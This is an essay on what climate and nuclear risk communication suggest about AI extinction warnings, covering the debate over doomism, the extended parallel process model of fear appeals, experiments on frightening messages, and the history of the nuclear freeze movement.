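# Lessons from climate and nuclear risk communication for AI extinction warnings

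## The case against frightening people, and the theory behind it

An extinction warning is a public statement that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. In the best-known example, from 30 May 2023, scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most advanced systems.

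The signatories ranked AI beside older dangers, which invited people to ask what campaigners against those dangers had learned. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, encouraged the comparison. He called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed, and he argued that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should put the same effort into AI. The sentence didn't mention climate change, though climate scientists signed it. Yet the most familiar objection to extinction warnings comes from the climate movement. According to this objection, the movement spent decades frightening the public and drove people to despair. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a threat in order to change what people think or do. The objection is that fear appeals about the end of the world breed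 fatalism, the belief that nothing people do, alone or together, will change the outcome.

### Michael Mann on doomism

Michael Mann, a climatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has made the best-known version of this argument about climate. He uses "doomism" to mean the claim that it is too late to prevent catastrophe. In *The New Climate War* (2021), he wrote that doomism is arguably a greater threat to climate action than outright denial. His argument combines claims about science, psychology and motives, and each needs its own evidence.

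The scientific objection to the doomers is that they have their facts wrong. In a 2024 talk at Harvard, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says*, Mann addressed the belief that thawing permafrost and other sources have already released enough methane to make extinction-level warming unavoidable. Its proponents cite the "Great Dying" of 250 million years ago, which killed about 90 per cent of species. Mann replied that the belief fits neither the latest research on that event nor the evidence about today's atmosphere.

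His claim to the same audience that there was still time to keep warming below 1.5°C was less well supported. The year 2024 was the first calendar year to exceed that level. One year above 1.5°C does not mean the target has been missed, because the target refers to a long-term average. But *Climate expert warns of energy catastrophe* (Lal, 2025) reports that in late 2025 Kevin Anderson, a professor of energy and climate change at the University of Manchester, told a meeting of politicians in Westminster that the goal was no longer viable.

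Mann has become more confident over time that talk of doom discourages action. At Harvard he said that doomism "potentially leads us down a path of inaction". A year later, he and the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez dropped the "potentially". They wrote in *Action on climate change faces new threat*, an article taken from their book *Science Under Siege* (2025), that talk of doom leads many people who might have campaigned to see the effort as "a hopeless cause". Their examples are tweets in which self-described doomers accuse Mann and his fellow climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe of peddling "hopium". These tweets show disagreement within the movement, but they don't show anyone giving up. Bendell argues the opposite in *The biggest mistakes in climate communications, part 2*, saying that despair and anxiety can push people into activism and that optimism tends to go with doing less. Deciding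 between these views requires experiments and surveys.

Mann holds that polluters and oil-exporting states deliberately encourage doomism because it moves the people most likely to campaign "to the sidelines". Mann and Hotez say these interests benefit in two ways, because some activists lose heart and the rest turn on the scientists, with bots and trolls starting fights that sincere users then join. The article names no company and cites no document in support. Even if the charge is true, it shows only what polluters believe about the effects of doomism, and they could be wrong.

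### The scientists Mann calls soft doomists

Mann and Hotez also describe "soft doomism", the view that cutting emissions will not by itself prevent catastrophic warming. They apply the term to Anderson and to James Hansen, whose early predictions of warming proved accurate. Neither man tells people to give up. Hansen recommends geoengineering, meaning deliberate interventions in the climate such as spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere. Mann and Hotez think geoengineering is dangerous and complain that Hansen confuses pessimistic assumptions about policy with claims about physics.

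That complaint points to something real. Mann said at Harvard that the remaining obstacles to 1.5°C were "entirely political", so when he says the target is reachable he means that nature does not rule it out. A scientist who calls the target dead may mean only that governments have left it too late to do what nature would still allow. Both can be right. (Hansen does disagree about the physics as well, since he thinks the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide than most of his colleagues do.)

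Anderson told Simms (2020), in *Turning delusion into climate action*, that many senior colleagues had for years said in private that there was no hope of staying below 2°C. He disagreed at the time, and saw "a thin thread of hope". Some of the same people then publicly supported the harder target of 1.5°C. Anderson thought this was well meant but arrogant, because the scientists were deciding for themselves what was politically viable and adjusting their assumptions to reach conclusions that fitted. He believes the world would be in a significantly different place if academics had spoken bluntly, though he concedes that nobody can know whether bluntness would have brought the changes now required. In an interview reported in Salix Finance's *The future is not fixed*, he said, "I'm not hopeful, but I don't think it's hopeless," and described a scientist's job as informing the public without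 sugarcoating or overplaying the findings.

Anderson's position matters for AI because it does not depend on how fear affects an audience. Someone who believes the danger is extreme cannot switch to a cheerful message without misleading people.

The label "doomist" is also political. The geographer Mike Hulme has argued for about fifteen years that warnings of imminent global catastrophe are not scientifically justified and do no political good, a view that sounds close to Mann's. But Hulme (2021) notes in *The Manichean Mann* that Mann puts him on "the wrong side", among the contrarians.

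Mann does not object to alarming people either. He calls for urgency and agency together, a formula that gives Behavioral Scientist's *Urgency and Agency* its title. When he and Hotez discussed their book with the economist Paul Krugman, Hotez said that "we're heading towards an apocalypse, unless we can figure this out" (Krugman, 2025, *Science Under Siege*). *The Scientists Who Declared War on Half of America* (Pielke, 2026), a hostile review, quotes a passage from the book warning of the collapse of civilisation "unless we find a way to overcome antiscience". Both warnings are frightening, but both leave open the possibility of avoiding disaster. People who cite Mann against all frightening messages therefore misstate his view.

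### Who applied the lesson to AI

Others, not Mann, have applied the case against frightening people to AI. When Mann brought up AI in the conversation with Krugman, he worried about "infinite disinformation" and did not mention extinction.

In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023), an early attempt to draw such lessons, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman attributes progress on climate policy to patience. In the 1970s solar panels cost about 400 times what they do now, and political will was lacking. Scientists, inventors and advocates kept working, and organisations spent years building relationships with politicians, until large laws such as the US Inflation Reduction Act became possible. Newman concludes that panic is a poor strategy and that a "doomer" attitude causes depression and inactivity. He wants advocates to describe AI risk as solvable and to offer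 people constructive things to do today. His evidence on the psychology is thin. He quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had noticed that articles about climate anxiety rarely feature people who act because of it.

A climate practitioner reached a similar view three years later in *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026). The author writes that the climate movement "leaned too heavily on fear", causing "a lot of denial and helplessness", but cites no study, so the claim rests only on long professional experience. The author's advice is partly about which risks to discuss. AI safety advocates lead with engineered pathogens, coups and attacks on infrastructure, but in a survey by Anthropic, job loss topped the public's list of worries at 64 per cent and rogue AI came last at 27 per cent. At a United Nations meeting on AI governance that the author describes, the loudest applause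 went to a call for action on AI's effects on children.

In 2023, the scientist and essayist Erik Hoel drew the opposite lesson from the same movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes his advice that AI safety advocates should study what works for climate activists, "which is basically panic, lobbying, and outrage". The protest group Stop AI, which has barricaded OpenAI's offices, took its inspiration from the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, according to Techdirt.

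Hoel and Newman agree on more than their slogans suggest. Hoel also rejects giving up, and says the right response in 1970 was activism even though nobody had a complete plan. Newman also wants organisation and lobbying. They disagree about tone. That is hard to settle from the history they both cite, because the climate movement used fear, hope, lobbying and cheaper technology at the same time, and neither writer separates the effect of tone from the effects of the others.

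Other advocates recruit people from the climate movement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for online creators, including former climate activists, who had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation. The fellowship is part of a wider drive to convince the public that superintelligent AI could end human civilisation. Opponents have also noticed the resemblance between AI and climate warnings. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, published in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, uses it to dismiss both.

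### The extended parallel process model

Much of the advice about fear rests on the extended parallel process model, a theory that the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992. Researchers had by then spent four decades testing fear appeals, mostly about health, and had got contradictory results. More fear sometimes produced more change and sometimes less. Witte proposed that the outcome also depends on whether the audience believes it can do anything about the threat.

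In the model, a person who hears a warning makes two appraisals in order. The first is of the threat, both its severity (how bad would it be?) and the person's susceptibility (how likely is it to happen to me?). If either seems trivial, the person feels no fear, skips the second appraisal, and ignores the message, including any advice in it.

If the threat seems serious, fear rises and the person then appraises two kinds of efficacy. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. When efficacy is high, the person turns to danger control, which means thinking about the threat and acting to reduce it. Low efficacy leads instead to fear control, in which the person tries to get rid of the feeling without reducing the danger, for example by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or deciding that the warner is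 manipulating people. Perceived threat thus determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or the fear. They switch to fear control when perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy, so a communicator who keeps raising the threat without raising efficacy will at some point make things worse.

Witte and colleagues later turned this into a twelve-item questionnaire, with three items for each of the four beliefs. They subtracted the threat score from the efficacy score. A positive result predicts danger control, and a negative result predicts fear control.

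Newman's two requests match the model's two kinds of efficacy. Calling the problem solvable raises response efficacy, and giving people something to do today raises self-efficacy. Mann's "urgency and agency" nearly summarizes the theory. But the model doesn't support messages that are only positive, because people who feel no threat have no reason to act. It also implies that the panic in Hoel's recipe should lead to fear control on its own, while adding lobbying gives people a way to act on the threat.

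### Scoring a warning

"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. "It" is superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything. The book argues for an international ban, but many more people will see the title than read the argument, so it is fair to judge the title as a warning on its own.

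A specific request can then follow them. Michael Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer that the task is less to convince people than to tell them they can "let your representatives know that something is happening". The table rates each belief from 1 to 5 for a reader who finds the warning credible. The ratings are illustrative judgements about the wording, and no one has tested them on an audience.

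| Message | Severity | Susceptibility | Response efficacy | Self-efficacy | Efficacy minus threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 − 9 = −6 |
| The same, plus "Write to your representative and ask for an international ban" | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 − 9 = −1 |

Severity is at its maximum, and susceptibility falls just short of it because everyone dies only if somebody builds the AI. The title implies that nobody should build it, a response that would work perfectly if everyone complied. But "anyone" means that a single defector is enough, and an ordinary reader does not run an AI laboratory, so the model predicts fear control.

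The request raises self-efficacy most, since nearly anyone can write a letter. It raises response efficacy less, because the reader may doubt that a letter in one country will restrain a company in another. The message still needs a reason to think the ban could work, and precedents are the obvious candidates. Hendrycks cited cooperation over nuclear weapons. Mann, in an interview that the Harvard Gazette reported, cited environmental problems that policy had already solved, such as the hole in the ozone layer, which countries tackled through the Montreal Protocol treaty. If such examples raised a reader's response efficacy from 3 to 5, the reader would end at +1, in danger control.

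A sceptic who thinks superintelligence is centuries away scores 1 on susceptibility and dismisses the warning. Asking that reader to act is useless, and there is no need to worry about causing despair.

### Conditional and fatalist warnings

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a conditional warning: it names a catastrophe and a way to avoid it. So is a remark by the physicist Max Tegmark, quoted by Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, that if companies can go on legally launching superintelligence with no equivalent of a drug regulator, the chance of losing control is "definitely over 90%". A fatalist warning has no such exit. Newman draws the line between "a problem we can work at" and "a doom we are helpless to prevent". Only the second is doomism in Mann's sense, but listeners do not always hear the condition. Dahlgren calls Yudkowsky the archetypal AI doomer, who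 "seems to think AGI will inevitably kill everyone", and offers the book's title as evidence, "if" and all. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most tasks.)

Yudkowsky has come closer to fatalism elsewhere. On April Fools' Day 2022, he published a post on the forum LessWrong, usually known as "Death with Dignity", declaring that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making advanced AI safe. Since survival was out of reach, he wrote, people in the field should help humanity die with more dignity. The questions and answers at the end of the post leave it unclear how seriously he meant it.

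Even in this post, Yudkowsky asks people to keep working. He measures dignity by the base-2 logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling a tiny chance adds about one unit, whether the chance rises from one in a million to two in a million or from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. A researcher can therefore add dignity while expecting humanity not to survive. In Witte's terms, he was asking people to act when response efficacy was close to zero, which should lead most audiences to fear control. But his LessWrong readers were not a typical audience, since many had already given their careers to the problem.

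A conditional warning can also become fatalistic without any change in its wording. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how the 1.5°C target became "a cliff edge in a lot of people's heads", although the science pointed to many separate thresholds. When warming in 2024 exceeded 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain quickly that they had not lost, and fell back on saying that every fraction of a degree matters. Anyone who warns that the world must act on AI before a certain year or capability arrives takes the same risk, because once that point has passed, only the prediction of catastrophe remains.

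## Experiments on frightening messages about health, climate and AI

Researchers have tested frightening messages about AI for only a few years, so much of the evidence comes from health and climate change. The results depend heavily on what researchers measure. A message can persuade people that a danger is serious without making them more willing to sign a petition about it, so this section groups the experiments by whether they measured concern, support for policies or action.

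### Two reviews of fear in health campaigns

In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined 248 samples containing 27,372 people. The studies compared people who saw a frightening message, usually about health, with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. That puts the average person in the frightened group ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement meant to assure people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions in which fear backfired and found none.

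Peters, Ruiter and Kok had reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Threatening Communication* (2013). They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, not just intentions, which left six studies. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high, but had no reliable effect when efficacy was low. This is roughly what the extended parallel process model predicts.

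The reviews differ partly because many of Tannenbaum's studies measured attitudes and intentions, which are easier to shift than behaviour. They also define low efficacy differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked at whether the message contained an efficacy statement. But a smoker who reads a warning without advice already knows that quitting is possible and helps, so an audience can have plenty of efficacy even when the message lacks such a statement. Peters and colleagues chose experiments designed to make efficacy low. Their six studies are also too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

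For AI, the narrower review may be the better guide, because people probably feel low efficacy when an extinction warning gives them nothing to do. Even then, Peters and colleagues would predict that the warning has no effect, which is a milder failure than driving people to despair.

### Concern and belief

The best-known evidence that dire warnings cause disbelief is in *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011). Feinberg and Willer gave 97 students at Berkeley a news article on global warming that ended either with catastrophe or with possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly that the world is just, the catastrophic ending increased scepticism about warming and the hopeful one reduced it. Feinberg and Willer reasoned that a disaster that strikes innocent children contradicts the belief that people get what they deserve, and that denying the disaster protects the belief.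 In a second study, 45 volunteers did a word puzzle that primed them to think of the world as either just or unjust, then watched frightening climate videos. Those primed to see the world as just were more sceptical afterwards than the other group, and less willing to cut their own emissions.

The samples are small and the effect depends on a particular belief about justice, so the results don't show that frightened people in general stop believing. Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic vs. pessimistic endings in climate change appeals*, also varied how a climate message ended, and found that the pessimistic ending made people think the risk was greater.

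For AI, the most direct comparison of tone comes from a master's dissertation by Johanna, a student at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. The first article described only the dangers, the second emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk most. On a seven-point scale for existential risk, 9 per cent of its readers chose the highest rating, against 2 per cent of the control group. The share choosing the lowest rating was a third of the control group's, which suggests that the article did not mainly provoke disbelief. However, readers found it less credible than the other articles, which reduced its effect.

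Critics of extinction warnings also worry that the warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present effects on society or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. These results are evidence against distraction among individual readers, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open whether extinction warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

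Concern also rises after messages about smaller AI dangers. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a study led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim and others gave statistics. Readers of every version were more concerned afterwards.

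Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event where Soares gave a talk based on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. So the title that scored worst under Witte's model did not lead these newcomers to dismiss the danger. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with that title, there was no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree.

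### Support for policies

Frightening messages have less of an advantage when researchers ask about policy. Johanna asked participants whether they would support a federal agency to regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. The hopeful article produced the highest average, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that hopeful messages work better than frightening ones.

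People who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation. The hopeful article frightened readers less, but it seems to have made up for this because they found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work. This fits Witte's model.

The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. It increased support, while the hopeful article reduced it. This makes sense because someone who has just read that researchers are making progress on safety has less reason to want them to stop. Campaigners for a pause and campaigners for a regulator could therefore sensibly choose different articles based on the same experiment.

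Johanna urges caution about the results, saying that the study tested too many things without robust hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each tone, so the articles may have differed in some other way that mattered, as a commenter pointed out.

Some policies may not need the extinction argument. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the firm Engagious found that respondents supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The firm also tried to worry people by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, perhaps partly because of who gave the warnings.

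### Sharing, clicking and planting trees

In the largest climate experiment, the most effective intervention depended on the outcome measured. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, alongside a control group that read an unrelated text. One intervention presented the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style intended to arouse negative emotions. It increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 per cent, more than any other intervention. Other interventions produced the largest increases in belief and policy support, which were much smaller, at 2.3 and 2.6 per cent.

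Participants could also do a tedious task, picking out certain numbers from a page, and the researchers paid for a tree to be planted for each page completed. None of the eleven interventions increased tree planting. The frightening message reduced it compared with a control group, which is evidence that the message was harmful and not just weak. Fear may not have caused the drop, because several interventions lowered tree planting, including some not designed to frighten anyone. People who have already worked through an intervention may have less patience for pages of numbers.

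Frightening messages did better in a field trial. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with Extinction Rebellion to test posts on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. People had told the researchers that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. But urgent messages that told people what to do, paired with pictures of climate damage such as local floods, produced more engagement, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. This agrees with the result on sharing, since engaging with a post is also easy. The trial also shows that people can misjudge which messages will move them.

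Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, found a similar gap between opinion and action on another subject. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of defending protest rights with an unrelated text, using 3,493 adults in the UK. All five improved attitudes. Only one, which described protests that had succeeded, increased the share of people who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, by 2 percentage points. Warning that a basic right was under threat made people no more willing to act than the unrelated text did, but warning that the police could turn their new powers on any cause did increase willingness. The Lab used more than 30 texts for each approach, which makes it less likely that a single well-written text produced the result.

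### Two rankings of AI messages

Two studies have ranked extinction against other AI harms, and it came last in both. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs ranked first and children second.

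In the detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the weakest "across all demographics".

Social Change Lab published its own AI trial in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On the Lab's index, environmental harms reportedly scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The Lab probably scaled the index to the strongest harm, since the top score is exactly 100, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers were willing to act or that extinction put people off. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

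Jobs ranked first in the American study but well below environmental harms in the British one, partly because the American study had no environmental theme. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people care deeply about jobs but rarely connect the threat to politics, because they see retraining as their own responsibility. Someone could easily call a message about jobs compelling and then take no political action. The American participants were judging messages, and the Facebook trial gives a reason to doubt such judgements.

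Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and the paper recommends the approach suggested by the foundation's earlier polling. They do not dismiss the risk of extinction. They say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but they think this makes them unusual.

### Three proposed barriers

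Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak. The first, based on terror management theory, is that people avoid reminders of death. The theory holds that such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues expect most people to dismiss "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" after it catches their attention.

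Another barrier is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. It makes a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster feel unrealistic. The last barrier is that people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives (the self-reference effect), and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

The experiment did not measure any of these barriers, and its results fit some better than others. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet that theme did better than inequality and mental health. Messages about children did well too, and focus groups repeatedly brought up the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots. Other evidence also casts doubt on terror management theory. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated one of the theory's classic experiments in 21 laboratories,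 and thinking about death did not have the predicted effect.

The self-reference effect fits better, because jobs and children are part of people's own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain why the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After* could move its audience, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and in many cases remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, extinction warnings might become more effective as people gain experience of AI systems that escape control, whereas an aversion to death would not fade with that experience.

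### Weak messages and harmful messages

A message is weak if it achieves less than the alternatives, and harmful if it leaves people less concerned or less active than they would have been without it. Ranking messages against each other can show that one is weak, but not that it is harmful. Suppose 10 people in 100 would sign a petition after seeing no message, 12 after a message about extinction and 16 after a message about jobs. The extinction message ranks last but still adds two signatures. If instead 6 people signed after the extinction message and 9 after the one about jobs, the ranking would be the same, but both messages would have reduced the number of signatures. Distinguishing the two cases requires a comparison with people who saw neither message.

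| Study | People | Compared with | Outcome | Result of the frightening or extinction message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and Willer, first study | 97 US students | Hopeful ending | Belief in warming | Lower among strong believers in a just world |
| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | No article | Perceived AI risk | Higher |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people, US and UK | Other AI headlines | Concern about present harms | No reduction |
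| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk | Same people beforehand | Estimated AI risk | Up 6 points |
| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | No article | Support for regulation | Higher, with no significant difference from hope |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | 59,440 people, 63 countries | Unrelated text | Sharing | Up 12.1 per cent |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | 59,440 people, 63 countries | Unrelated text | Tree planting | Lower |
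| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Five other AI themes | Most and least compelling message | Last of six |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Other AI harms | Willingness to act | 14, against 100 for the top harm |

The evidence of harm is therefore limited to a small experiment on belief in a just world and a drop in tree planting that tiredness might explain. Both concern climate change. There is better evidence that extinction is a weak way to mobilise the general public, since two studies in different countries support it.

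In the invented example, a campaigner who has one chance to reach 100 people still loses four signatures by talking about extinction. But counting signatures this way assumes they are equally valuable, and people who sign because of jobs may want money for retraining, which does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that concern about everyday harms will make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. Their experiment did not test whether people recruited through concerns about jobs or children would later support limits on superintelligence.

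In nearly all these experiments, participants also see only one message and answer questions soon afterwards. Hearing warnings for years could make people take the danger more seriously, or it could bore or exhaust them. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear worked better for one-time actions than for repeated ones, which is discouraging for movements that need members to keep taking part.

A control group doesn't solve this problem. By 2025 many of the people in it had already heard that AI might end humanity, so the experiments measured the effect of one more warning. If earlier warnings had made some participants fatalistic, random assignment would have spread those people evenly across the groups, and comparing the groups would not have revealed that effect.

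## What followed the warnings outside the laboratory

The longest record of how repeated warnings affect people concerns nuclear weapons. By the mid-1980s, Americans had been hearing for forty years that a nuclear war might kill them all, and researchers had been surveying them throughout. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) drew on more than 50 of these studies. In one of them, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three. About 70 per cent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, and 77 per cent wanted both superpowers to freeze their arsenals. Yet most people said they seldom worried about nuclear war, and most took no action, such as writing to politicians, joining a group or signing a petition.

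### Psychic numbing

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied survivors of Hiroshima, called this state psychic numbing, the shutting down of feeling in the face of mass death. He thought people know the danger, but the effort of not feeling it leaves them unable to act.

*Scared stiff*, a 1986 article by Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, turned Lifton's idea into advice for campaigners. Their main example was Helen Caldicott, a paediatrician whose speeches described what a small nuclear warhead would do if it went off then and there. Activists called these speeches "bombing runs", and thousands had joined the movement after hearing one. But in 1984 Jane Wales, who ran Physicians for Social Responsibility, the group Caldicott had revived, said the time for such speeches had passed. She realised this when someone interrupted one to say,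 "We know all that, but what can we do?"

Sandman and Valenti knew that most research pointed the other way, with reviews at the time finding that scarier messages changed people more. They replied that the experiments had tested people who cared too little about risks such as tooth decay or tetanus. Graphic talk about house fires may sell smoke alarms, but it doesn't help someone whose house is already burning. They guessed that a frightening speech would energise committed people and rouse apathetic ones, but make people who were already numb even more so.

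They called this a wager, and the evidence for numbing was thin. Fiske points to a more ordinary explanation: most people do almost nothing political beyond voting, whatever the subject, and nobody had found signs that they expected their actions to matter. A numb person and an uninterested one would both tell an interviewer that they rarely think about nuclear war, so researchers could not use the surveys to tell them apart.

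Sandman and Valenti's advice holds up better than their diagnosis. They wanted campaigners to appeal to anger at those responsible, love for the people and places at risk, and hope of reaching an achievable goal. They also wanted people to act early, starting with a step that was easy, public and likely to feel effective. Petitioners had noticed that people were more willing to read the leaflet after signing than before. Sandman and Valenti explained this by cognitive dissonance, the theory that people look for beliefs to justify what they have already done.

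Fiske's description of the activists supports the point about hope. They thought about nuclear war often and pictured it in detail. They believed that citizens could prevent it, but not that anyone could survive it. Survivalists believed that they could survive a nuclear war but that citizens could not prevent one. They still built shelters and stored food, which shows that fatalism about a catastrophe can redirect effort as well as end it.

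### *The Day After*

In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath. More than 80 million people watched. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among films that mobilised the public and say it affected opinion and policy, but the results of the study they cite are more mixed.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower and had less desire to survive one. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Schofield and Pavelchak called the reaction depressive. Yet more people intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. This fits poorly with Witte's model, which predicts that people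 turn to managing their fear when the threat seems greater than their ability to counter it.

Few of those intentions seem to have become political action. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran national telephone surveys on the night of the broadcast, before and after the film, and examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups. They found that the film neither started a new crusade nor transformed views on armaments. The one surprise was a rally of support for President Reagan.

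Fiske, who reviewed dozens of efforts to measure the film's effects, reports that study after study found no change in policy preferences. People thought about nuclear war more, but only for a few weeks. Some rang an antinuclear telephone line, mostly for information. Support for a freeze was already high, which left little room for it to grow, and the film did not address policy or whether political action works. (Fiske also reports no effect on people's sense of political efficacy, so the studies disagree about whether it fell.)

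The publicity makes it hard to isolate the film's own effect. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in people who hadn't watched it, probably because the controversy had reached them too. In a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Powell adds that the sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982, the year before the broadcast.

### The Nuclear Freeze

The year that fear peaked was also a remarkable one for the antinuclear movement. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign grew out of a proposal by Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking only the United States to stop. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop.

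Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that nearly a million people marched in New York in June 1982, in what was then the largest political rally in American history. The freeze campaign collected more than 2.3 million signatures, and that autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. Widespread fear plainly did not prevent mass mobilisation, and it may have helped. Reagan's arms build-up, the support of churches and unions, and a simple demand that people could vote for also helped. Sandman and Valenti thought that the freeze had attracted millions because it offered credible hope, and that many drifted away by 1985 when that hope faded.

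The campaign also provoked a backlash from the government, whose officials toured the country attacking the freeze. Reagan said that foreign agents had helped to start it, a claim the FBI's report did not support. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. Reagan won re-election in 1984, and the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

Historians disagree about what the movement achieved. Wittner credits it with turning Reagan towards arms control. In April 1982, shortly after senators introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war. In autumn 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner also argues that Western campaigners influenced the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who acknowledged a debt to antiwar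 organisations. The Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, a review of Henry Maar's history of the movement, likewise concludes that the movement changed the administration's rhetoric and policies.

Griffith (2025), reviewing Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, thinks such accounts exaggerate. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapon, as Reagan had proposed, rather than imposing a freeze. He secured it by stationing hundreds of new missiles in Europe, the kind of deployment the movement wanted to stop, and then trading them away.

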